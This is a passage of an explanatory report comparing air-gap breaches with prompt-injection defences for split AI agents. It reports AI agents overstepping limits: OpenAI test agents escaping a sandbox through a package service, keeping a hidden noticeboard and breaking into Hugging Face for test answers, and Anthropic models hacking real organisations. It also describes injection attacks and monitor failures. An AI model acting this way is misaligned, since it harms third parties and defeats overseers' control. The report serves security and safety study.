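The most useful result is that hiding the saved values from the planner lowered performance by only 3.4 percentage points. A planner can usually tell from a description alone whether it needs an earlier result. With the label checks on, later requests retrieved the right item 89.9% of the time when an earlier request had saved one. That rate drops to 73.4% if cases where nothing had been saved count as failures.

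The security figures are much less informative. Attacks almost never succeeded even when the planner could read everything in memory, so the test could hardly show that hiding the values helps. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these attacks barely test the memory, and want to see attacks designed to lie dormant. Two of the recorded successes against the full system were also scoring errors, in which the benchmark credited the attacker although the checker had rejected the plan. The loss of 27 percentage points from the label checks has been measured, but the case for SPA's memory rests, for now, on its design.

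SPA also keeps its labels only inside its own store. Suppose the policy allows an agent to copy a sentence from a stranger's email into the company wiki. When the agent reads the wiki a month later, the sentence gets whatever label the company assigned to the wiki-reading tool. If the company trusts its wiki, the stranger's sentence is now trusted too.

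## Human couriers and the users of AI agents

A USB drive can't cross an air gap unless somebody carries it, and some attackers rely on the people who do. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control systems had no internet connection. Most experts think the United States and Israel built the worm together, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*, but neither country has acknowledged it.

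### The contractors infected first

Stuxnet recorded the name of each computer it infected, which later let researchers trace the infections to their source. The security company Symantec examined more than 3,000 copies and traced them to five organisations, which it did not name. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) names them, with varying confidence, as Iranian companies. Four worked in industrial automation. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, which developed and tested Iran's centrifuges, although Kaspersky could not rule out another company with a similar name.

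Engineers from automation companies take laptops, drives and project files into their customers' plants. An attacker who infects one of these companies' computers may therefore reach an isolated plant without recruiting anyone. Kaspersky concluded that Stuxnet's makers targeted such companies for this reason and that the plan probably worked.

The worm may not have needed a USB drive to reach the contractors. It infected Foolad Technic, an automation company in Isfahan, within hours of its makers finishing that version. Kaspersky thinks this almost rules out a drive, because nobody could have delivered one so quickly. The worm did need a courier later, to get from a contractor to the plant, but Kaspersky did not identify that person.

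Unwitting couriers are also hard for the attacker to control. In March 2010 the worm infected Behpajooh, another automation company, and a month later it spread from there to what was probably Iran's largest steelmaker. It then reached thousands of computers in two or three months, including some in Russia and Belarus.

### The reported Dutch recruit

Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *Revealed*, reported that the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had recruited an Iranian engineer who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic. This agent gave Stuxnet's makers information about the plant and later helped deliver the worm. The agent either used a flash drive or infected the computer of an engineer at the plant, according to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel*. The account relied on four intelligence sources, according to The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole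 planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program*.

In January 2024, after a two-year investigation, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the agent was someone else, a Dutch engineer named Erik van Sabben who was based in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The newspaper spoke to dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch intelligence services, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). One source said the worm entered Natanz on a water pump that van Sabben installed.

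SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* quotes Ralph Langner, who had analysed Stuxnet in depth, as objecting that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". It also reports that Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, could not confirm the pump story because the matter was still classified. The English-language accounts disagree about when van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident. SecurityWeek says it was two weeks after the attack, while DutchNews.nl says two years. In Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, the researcher Wouter Scherpenisse says nobody can be certain that the AIVD took an active part.

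Van Sabben may not have known what he was carrying. According to Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024), De Volkskrant reported that neither he nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation. His family remembered that he seemed to panic around the time of the attack, which suggests he knew or guessed something.

The reported visit took place in 2007, and the contractor infections date from 2009 and 2010, so the two accounts concern different versions of the worm and both could be true. But the public evidence does not establish who took any version into Natanz, on what device, or whether that person knew they were carrying it. The case for contractors is stronger because it comes from records inside the worm that two companies examined. The recruit account depends on sources outsiders can't question, and the reporters have already had to correct who they said the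 agent was once.

### Two American power plants

Couriers can carry malware across an air gap without a spy agency's involvement. The *ICS CERT Monitor* (2012), a newsletter from the American government's response team for industrial control systems, describes infections at two power plants.

In October 2012 a power company reported a virus in a turbine's control system. An outside technician had installed software updates from a USB drive during a planned shutdown, not knowing the drive was infected. The virus spread to about ten computers and delayed the plant's restart by about three weeks. ICS-CERT identified it in one version of its newsletter as a variant of Mariposa, and in another as crimeware, meaning malware that criminals use to make money. So perhaps no attacker intended the delay.

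At the second plant, an employee routinely used a USB drive to back up settings from the control system. When the drive began to malfunction, he asked the company's IT staff to check it, and their antivirus software found three pieces of malware. One was sophisticated and had also infected two engineering workstations essential to running the plant. Neither workstation had a backup, so a failed clean-up could have seriously disrupted operations. The investigators found no sign of the malware on the plant's other eleven operator stations.

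ICS-CERT recommended cleaning USB drives before each use, or using write-once discs. The agency did not say whether either plant had an air gap. The cases show how malware gets past whatever separation a plant has when its maintenance depends on USB drives.

### Unwitting, careless and recruited carriers

The technician who brought the updates did the job as expected and had no reason to suspect that the drive was infected. Telling such people to be careful does little good, so the plant has to scan the drive or stop the turbine's computers from running unapproved programs.

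A careless carrier skips a precaution he knows about. The employee with the backup drive may have been careless, but only if the plant had told him to scan it. ICS-CERT's advice to adopt a proper backup procedure suggests that the plant shared the blame. Training can help with carelessness, as can making the precaution quicker than the shortcut.

A recruited courier intends to get past the controls and may know where they are weak. The offline frameworks that ESET analysed appear to have depended on such people. Scanning may not stop them, so the organisation has to limit what any one person can bring in or take out alone.

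An attacker rarely needs to recruit anyone to reach an AI agent, because an email can reach it directly. A split agent gives almost no protection against a malicious user, because its planner is designed to do what the user asks. Unwitting and careless users are a more common concern. Developers can also be couriers.

| Person | What the person carries across | What the split does about it |
|---|---|---|
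| User who pastes | Outside text, directly to the planner | Nothing, because it treats the text as the user's own |
| User who approves | A value the reader supplied, such as a payee | Pauses the action, then relies on the user |
| User who believes a summary or clicks a link | A false claim, or private data in a web address | Little, unless the controller restricts links |
| Developer | Outside text built into the planner's prompt | Nothing, for as long as the mistake remains |

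### Copy and paste

Suppose Maria receives a long email from a supplier, pastes it into her assistant and types "deal with this". The planner reads the supplier's words as part of Maria's request. If the email contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details, the planner may add that step to its plan. Narisetty and colleagues describe this as a failure of the provenance labels at their source. The controller still checks the labels correctly, but they were wrong from the start.

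Maria is in the same position as the technician, because pasting an email is an ordinary way to use an assistant. A developer could reduce the risk by having the interface treat pasted text as untrusted and send it to the reader, but this would also stop the planner from following instructions that Maria pasted from her own notes.

Users can carry data out as well. Willison imagines an injected instruction that makes a model encode the private data it has been given as a string of seemingly meaningless characters, then tell the user to paste the string into a certain website to receive a funny picture. The model has no tools for sending the data itself, so the attack relies on the user to do it. Willison generally distrusts AI filters, but thinks a model that warns about such requests might be worth having, because a mistaken warning does little harm.

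### The developer's mistake

A developer can make Maria's mistake for every user. Suppose the developer of an email assistant adds the titles of the day's meetings to the planner's prompt so that the assistant can answer questions about the schedule. Anyone who can send a user a meeting invitation can now put text in the planner's prompt, though the change looks harmless and breaks nothing.

Narisetty and colleagues expect deployments to fail where a developer has to decide which part of a message, or which other agent's output, to trust. A wrong decision lasts longer than the threat from an infected drive, which someone has to carry across the air gap each time. It is also easier to fix, because one correction to the code protects everyone who installs it.

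### Misleading summaries

CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems check an agent's actions, so they don't protect against attacks that consist only of text for the user to read. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such attacks from their aims. If a hostile email makes the reader model leave the penalty clause out of a contract summary, and the user signs, the controller has had no tool call to block.

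The boundary has worked as designed, but the user has carried the attacker's influence past it. The danger grows as people rely on summaries instead of reading the originals. A summary may also seem more trustworthy than the stranger's email it came from because it appears in the assistant's window.

There is some evidence that people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, attribute this finding to *Are You Sure?* (2026), which describes experiments on a platform that gives people realistic tasks without telling them to expect a security test. *Are You Sure?* itself puts more weight on harmful actions by the agent than on false beliefs in the user. But a false belief is enough to cause harm when the user, rather than the agent, makes the payment.

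### Why CaMeL asks the user

In the example of Bob's document, CaMeL's interpreter can trace an unfamiliar address to the meeting notes but can't determine whether it is Bob's. Since blocking every such address would stop legitimate emails and allowing them all would let the attack through, the interpreter prompts the user, who may know whether the address is Bob's.

The same difficulty arises whenever untrusted content has to trigger an action. Narisetty and colleagues report that in such cases both CaMeL and RTBAS, another system that tracks where data came from, ask the user to endorse the action. The attacker can then try to fool the user, and the requests can also wear the user out.

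CaMeL's developers acknowledge user fatigue in a passage that Willison quotes. He adds that even experts can make mistakes when tired, citing Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that after clicking "approve" enough times, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

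### How often people approve

The largest published test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone proves little because most requests are probably safe, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers, who were told they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

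Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had seen 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a model to classify each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic was also justifying its decision to replace most approval requests with the automated check. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, which would be expected from approval fatigue.

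The split is still worth including alongside the automated check, because the check is a detector. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models with the check switched on. But the attacks had been developed against an older model, and the twelve defences in Nasr's study also did well until attackers adapted to them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

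A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these, and uninformative requests in 31. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how risky automatic approval is per action.

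*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people who frequently approve an agent's requests may do so out of habit, tiredness or a need to keep working, rather than trust. One practitioner who refused several requests watched the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

### What clearer requests change

An approval request normally describes only the next action, which may look harmless out of context. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user couldn't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

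Eighty volunteers each saw such requests presented in one of four ways, with 20 people for each. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
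| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information was associated with far fewer unsafe approvals. The benefit of the last step, which only reorganised the facts, is uncertain. After adjustment, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. In some of these actions, the fault was visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient. Participants approved 7 of 40 such actions with the best version and 10 of 40 with the full log. They had probably become more suspicious than ordinary users, since half of what they saw was unsafe.

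A person who approves 24.2% of unsafe requests is a weak last defence against an attacker who can keep trying. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 1 − 0.758⁵, or about 75%. With the short description, the chance is 1 − 0.45⁵, or about 98%.

The description must also come from somewhere the attacker can't influence. If the reader's output supplies the wording of the request, the attacker helps write the question the user answers. Hossain and colleagues therefore built their requests from a separate record of the agent's actions and ignored the agent's own account. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly proposes tying each approval to the exact effect of an action.

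A split agent is well suited to this because its controller already holds the real values and their provenance labels. CaMeL could show the full address and explain that it came from notes that six other people can edit, instead of asking whether to send an email to Bob. None of these experiments tested this kind of request.

### What fewer requests change

Whether asking users less often is a good cure for fatigue depends on what the system does instead. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, with no attacker involved. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

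One group had to approve each action individually. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. These rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity.

The rules failed mainly because people set most of them to "ask" and then usually said yes when asked. The 35 people set four rules each and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Between them they saw 245 unwanted actions, of which 148, or about 60%, went ahead under the rules. Users had approved 133 of those 148.

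Yan compared whole designs, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of fewer requests. It does suggest that reducing the number of requests helps little if people still approve most of them. A "never" rule also protects a tired user because, unlike an "ask" rule, it doesn't depend on the user's attention at that moment.

### Approval as a rare and serious decision

Defenders of approval can reply that these studies mostly tested it under bad conditions, with frequent interruptions or vague descriptions. They would let software decide on routine actions and ask the user only about a few that are irreversible, specific and well described. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently do read some requests, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach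 rather than because they have noticed a danger.

*Let the Agent Do It?* similarly proposes that requests could show whether the user will be able to undo an action, with stronger warnings for actions that can't be undone. A split agent might then read files without ever asking, always block payments to accounts named only in an email, and ask the user before sending a confidential document to a new recipient.

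In cross-domain practice, reviewers authorise documents leaving secret networks, which is a precedent for having users approve an agent's requests. These reviewers have expertise and inspection software that an agent's user usually lacks, and their job is to find reasons to refuse. The user wants the task finished and is usually busy with something else when the request appears.

The Australian Signals Directorate's warning about overloaded reviewers matches what Anthropic measured in its testers. However, none of the experiments on agents used a trained reviewer who had not made the original request, so they may understate how effective careful review can be.

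A company could create that role for its agents. Before an agent pays a new supplier, for instance, someone in the finance department could confirm the account by calling a number already on file. This would catch the altered invoice even if the employee who started the payment had approved it without looking. Someone using an assistant at home has no finance department, so the software has to refuse more on its own.

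## Unrecorded and permitted connections

A reviewer can refuse a dangerous file or payment only if it comes up for review. In several breaches, the attack bypassed review through a connection that the people guarding the boundary did not know about or did not consider a way in. In 2026, two AI companies found that models they were testing had reached the internet through such connections.

### The consultant's line at Davis-Besse

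On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm infected Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's nuclear power plant in Ohio. *Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent to other reactor operators, explains how it got in. FirstEnergy's firewall blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used to spread, but a consultant who supplied the company with software had a dedicated data line that joined the office network behind the firewall. The worm infected the consultant's server and travelled down that line into the office network, which was linked to the plant's network.

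The worm produced so much traffic that the plant's computers could not communicate. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the display that shows the reactor's main safety readings, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant's process computer, which was down for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The systems that control and protect the reactor kept working, so the regulator did not consider the event significant.

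Edward Markey (2003), a member of Congress, was not convinced by this. The reactor had no fuel in it that day, and he wrote to the regulator that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". The staff had removed the worm by shutting down the infected server, and Markey asked whether they could have done that safely with the reactor running.

The regulator had issued a security order about such connections eleven months earlier, in February 2002. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the engineers who maintained the plant's computers about it. Six months before the infection, Microsoft had released an update that would have protected the server, but those engineers did not know about that either.

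FirstEnergy then required its network staff to document every outside connection, which suggests they had no complete list before. It put a firewall between the office and the plant, and began to filter data entering the plant as strictly as data entering the company. It also installed the missing update and set up a process for reviewing later ones. The firewall is probably the most useful of these changes, because it still protects the plant when the list of connections is wrong.

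Davis-Besse had no air gap, so it isn't an example of one failing. Its firewall worked as its owners intended but didn't stop the worm, which took a route that bypassed it.

### How many connections the assessors found

Sean McGurk told a congressional subcommittee on 25 May 2011 that control and office networks had an average of 11 direct connections between them, and up to 250 in extreme cases. According to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Cybersecurity* (2011), he gave these figures in a spoken answer to a question and did not say how many of the connections the companies already knew about.

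Even careful record-keeping is unreliable with this many connections. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of recording each connection correctly, independently of the others. With 11 connections, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. With 250, it should expect to miss about 12.

McGurk also said that companies depend heavily on the boundary because many control systems are 10, 20 or 30 years old and their owners cannot add modern security software to them. The owners have to put this equipment inside a protected network or find another way to reduce the risk of leaving it connected. An unrecorded connection into such a network therefore exposes machines that have few defences of their own.

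### Operation Highland

An intruder can also reach an isolated network through a chain of computers, even if no computer outside the network has direct access to it. In June 2026 the security company Sygnia described such a case, which it named Operation Highland. Sygnia attributes the intrusion to Velvet Ant, a spying group it links to China. Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, reports that the group targeted a network segment with no direct internet connection, inside a major organisation that Sygnia has not named.

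The group first took over internet-facing servers. The Hacker News' *China-linked hackers backdoored Linux* (2026) reports that one of them, a web server, then relayed commands to computers inside the segment. The group also altered the software that checks passwords, so its activity looked like ordinary administration.

The segment that Muncaster (2026) calls air-gapped in *AI Autopsy* didn't meet Shirey's definition, because the intruders could open a session on a computer inside it without anyone carrying anything across. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, whom Muncaster interviewed, thinks security gaps often arise because defenders work from network diagrams while attackers look for what they can reach. The segment had no line to the internet on a diagram, but an attacker could still reach the segment by following one permitted connection to the next.

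The isolation hindered the defenders. According to Mitchell, they couldn't download clean copies of the altered software because most machines in the segment had no internet access. Installing the wrong version could also have locked the administrators out, so Sygnia rehearsed the repairs in a laboratory.

Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* notes that Sygnia does not say how the group first got into the internet-facing servers. The article also quotes Sygnia's warning that in such networks "the assumption of isolation can create a false sense of security". All the press accounts depend on Sygnia's investigation, and outsiders can't check it against the victim's records while the victim is anonymous.

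### Anthropic's tests that were online by mistake

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and often turn off the safeguards the released product would have. In one common exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text.

In July 2026 Anthropic checked whether any of its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. The prompts described the tests as simulations with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,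 the outside company whose test environment it was using.

Neither company knew about the connection until the review, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The models had no barrier to break through. Anthropic concluded that somebody should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and that monitoring the logs during the tests would have revealed the problem sooner.

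The first review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting records for the independent evaluation organisation METR, when it came across more runs that had had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from outside its hacking tests. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million records for Claude to examine. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

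Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models. The models had seemed to believe that the systems they attacked were simulated. By September Anthropic thought that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. In the case that worried it most, it replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A false statement about the boundary can therefore itself cause harm, by giving a model a reason to dismiss evidence that contradicts it.

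### OpenAI's package service

Nobody intended the connection in Anthropic's sandbox, but OpenAI deliberately allowed the one in its own. Models often need to install software during a task, so OpenAI gave them access to a package service, an internal store that fetches software from the internet on request. The service had direct internet access, though in many of these tests the models did not.

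OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents used this service in two unintended ways. They got it to contact the internet on their behalf, and they left messages in it for one another, although they were supposed to be working alone. In July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to their test.

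The dates below come from that account and from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a file to the package service, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the noticeboard, and sees forbidden internet access |
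| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the noticeboard, but the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashes the service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new noticeboard |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | Another security alert starts the investigation that uncovers the intrusion |

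OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, 55 days after the agents first reached the internet. Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The main difficulty seems to have been that different people knew different parts of what had happened. One team had seen the noticeboard in May, and the staff who answered the June alert had also identified it. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know it existed or understand its significance. They treated the outage as a security flaw in one piece of software, fixed the flaw, and restarted the tests. At Davis-Besse, too, the warning had reached the company but not the engineers who needed it.

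The evidence on these early warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the sightings in May and the alert in June. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent details that make it look careless.

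The test itself led agents to probe the boundary. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the noticeboard. An agent that never gives up on an impossible task will eventually try everything it can reach, including a package service that few designers would think of as part of the boundary.

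### What these cases can't tell us about split agents

The companies' sandboxes were meant to keep a model away from the internet. Neither company was testing a split agent, which uses a quarantined reader to keep hostile text away from a privileged planner, and an outsider's text didn't set off either company's incidents. The incidents are good evidence that capable organisations can be wrong about their own boundaries, but they don't measure how well a split agent resists prompt injection.

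One part of the OpenAI case comes closer to prompt injection. An agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised this was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the noticeboard with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. Some other agents read the noticeboard and refused to join in. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from one another. Narisetty and colleagues' threat model for agents already treats other agents' earlier outputs as untrusted, along with web pages, emails, files and saved memory.

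### Would a data diode have stopped it?

In *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, an article for OPSWAT, which sells data diodes, Dutta says of the breakout that a design based on diodes "would have blocked it at every stage". The design puts the models in a sealed zone with no route to the internet. Approved software and data enter through an inward diode.

The claim about the internet is largely right. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by misusing software, and a diode has no software setting that would let data flow backwards. On 19 July, agents created new public entry points in OpenAI's cloud network, potentially exposing some of its internal systems to internet traffic, but they couldn't have added the optical fibre that a diode leaves out. A diode would also have helped in Anthropic's case, where a wrong setting left the machines online, although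 Anthropic would have had to make sure its partner had installed the hardware.

However, the diode protects a zone only if the zone has no other way out, and besides the package service, OpenAI had allowed some tests to read web pages through a separate caching service. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated test used that caching service to write to Hugging Face with other people's login details, which they had found on the public internet. Dutta's article does not discuss this route. To close it as well, OpenAI would have had to copy in every page the models might need or give up tests that use the live web.

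Software packages raise the same problem. If agents can send out a request for a package and receive it through the inward diode, there is again a path in each direction, the kind of pairing the NCSC warns against. It is safer for staff to choose the packages in advance, but a test then stops when it needs one that nobody thought of.

The noticeboard is a harder problem for OPSWAT's claim, because a diode around the sealed zone would not change a package store inside it. Dutta's design keeps such a store there, where all the agents can use it. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login so that they could fetch software, and that login also let them write, so the first noticeboard did not depend on a flaw or on the internet.

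A noticeboard does less damage without the internet, but agents could still use it to pass each other answers, which would spoil the test, or to share ways of attacking the systems inside the zone. A sealed zone would have blocked one abuse of the store. On 9 July, agents replaced an item that OpenAI's computers would have trusted. The store fetched the agents' version from an outside account. OpenAI found no evidence that any computer ran the replacement.

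A company could remove the noticeboard by giving each test its own copy of the store and deleting it afterwards, or by making the store read-only for agents. OpenAI first tried tightening the permissions on the existing service, but within three days agents found another place in it to leave text. After the July break-in, OpenAI removed the service from these test environments.

### Mislabelled text in a split agent

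In a split agent, the equivalent of an unrecorded connection is outside text with the provenance label "trusted". The text passes the controller's label check, so the controller shows it to the planner.

Suppose a shop's assistant can look up customers' records. The developer labels the results as trusted because the database belongs to the shop. But each record includes delivery notes typed by the customer, so any customer can send text to the planner. The controller is in the same position as FirstEnergy's firewall, which enforced its rules correctly on other traffic but did not check the harmful traffic.

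After such a mistake, the split no longer protects the agent against a hostile delivery note. The planner may still ignore the note, as models often do, but the agent again depends on the model's judgement.

The four cases each have a rough counterpart.

| Connection | Counterpart in a split agent | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant's line at Davis-Besse | A new tool whose results a developer labels as trusted by mistake | Label each field by who can write to it |
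| Internet access that Anthropic did not know about | A result with no label, which the controller treats as trusted | Treat missing labels as untrusted |
| Chain of servers in Operation Highland | Outside text that reaches the planner by way of an internal record | Keep the original label when copying text |
| OpenAI's package service | A store that several agents can write to and read | Separate stores, or an untrusted label on everything in them |

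The default for missing labels matters most because it determines whether anyone will notice a mistake. If the controller treats unlabelled text as untrusted, the planner can't read it, so a forgotten label will probably make a task fail and a user complain. If the controller treats the text as trusted, as the deployed form of FIDES does, the task still works, and an attacker may be the first to discover the error. Narisetty and colleagues list fail-safe defaults, which refuse access unless somebody has explicitly granted it, among the design principles from 1975 that they think apply to agents.

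Agents with strict label checks already complete far fewer tasks, and under the safer default each missing label adds another failure. Developers who get complaints about these failures may respond by marking whole sources as trusted, which replaces missing labels with wrong ones. It would be better to require developers to state who can write to a source before the agent can use it. This would prevent missing labels, though developers could still give wrong answers.

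A chain like the one in Operation Highland is the hardest to spot in an agent. Suppose the reader model summarises a stranger's email, a tool saves the summary in a customer's file, and another tool later shows that file to the planner as company data. Each step looks reasonable to the developer who wrote it, but to see the whole path, someone has to trace the text from the stranger's email onward.

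### Checking the boundary

The remedy at Davis-Besse was a list of connections. Such a list is easy to make and gives someone responsibility for each entry, but it includes only the connections people believe exist. Anthropic's first review had a similar weakness because it searched only the runs that the company thought could have reached the internet. The wider search worked better because it looked for traces of actual internet access in all the runs.

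A company can also try to get through its own boundary. In its August report, OpenAI promises automated tests in which its own models look for ways around the isolation, and tripwires that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. OpenAI argues that checking once is not enough, because several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can combine to open a gap. It had tested and approved its sandbox before the incident, but the agents used previously unknown flaws. A test like this can prove that a route exists. If it finds none, there may still be one that this tester missed, though the result is more reassuring the more capable and persistent the tester was.

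OpenAI also plans to put two independent layers of network controls around high-risk tests, so that one mistake does not create a way out. This resembles FirstEnergy's second firewall. The plan works only if the layers don't share a weakness, such as a service that both allow through.

Another check is to monitor what the models write as they reason. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after the fact, having improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from the incident. Anthropic had more mixed results with a new monitor of the same general kind, which would have missed its most worrying case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A record of network traffic avoids this problem because it shows a connection to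 a real address regardless of the model's reasoning.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This addresses the error made on 27 June, when the staff who answered the alert correctly linked it to the test but let the test continue.

The company is also developing tools that would let staff quickly find and halt every test of a given kind. In the summer, though, the delay came before the order to stop. More than seven weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the decision on 19 July to shut the test down.

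Developers of split agents could use a simpler test than any of these. They could run the same task twice with the same plan, changing only the text of a stranger's email, and compare everything the controller sends the planner. In Willison's design, the planner's input should be identical in both runs because it receives only placeholder names. In a design that lets through a yes-or-no answer, only that answer may differ. Any other difference reveals a path from the email to the planner, even if the reader has reworded the text. This is a practical version of the noninterference property that Garby and colleagues proved for their language.

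The test takes little effort, and developers could repeat it after every change to the code, which nobody can do with the cables in a power station. But it can find only the paths that the chosen tasks use. A developer who doesn't realise that customers can edit the delivery notes won't think to change them between the two runs. So the developer should begin by asking who can write to each source the agent can read.

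## Return paths: what feedback costs and what it leaks

If the planner's input stays the same whatever a stranger writes in an email, the stranger can't influence the plan, but the planner also can't respond to anything useful in the email. Owners of data diodes face the same restriction, and engineers have spent decades looking for ways around it.

### Sending without a reply

The sending side of a diode gets no confirmation that a file has arrived, so engineers send spare data in case some goes missing. Suppose a link loses one packet in a thousand at random and a file takes 1,000 packets. The complete file arrives only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Sending every packet twice raises this to 99.9% but doubles the traffic. With error correction, the sender instead adds one packet to every ten, calculated from those ten, so the receiver can rebuild one missing packet in each group. The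 receiver then gets the complete file about 99.5% of the time, with only 10% more traffic.

Neither method helps if the receiving computer is switched off. The sender can learn this only from an acknowledgement, and the network's ordinary acknowledgements can't cross a diode. Dave's master's thesis, *Air-Gapped Network*, proposes that the software handling the files report on each transfer instead, and presents this as overcoming the limits of one-way communication. But the report needs a return path, and it would itself be data entering a power station whose diode only lets data out, or leaving a secret network whose diode only lets data in.

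### The Pump

Even an acknowledgement that contains only the word "received" can leak a secret through its timing. Kang and Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory analysed this leak in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993). In their example, a less secret computer sends messages to a more secret one and waits for each acknowledgement before sending the next. Malware on the more secret computer acknowledges after a short wait to signal a 0, or after twice as long to signal a 1. A second malicious program, on the less secret computer, reads the bits by timing the waits.

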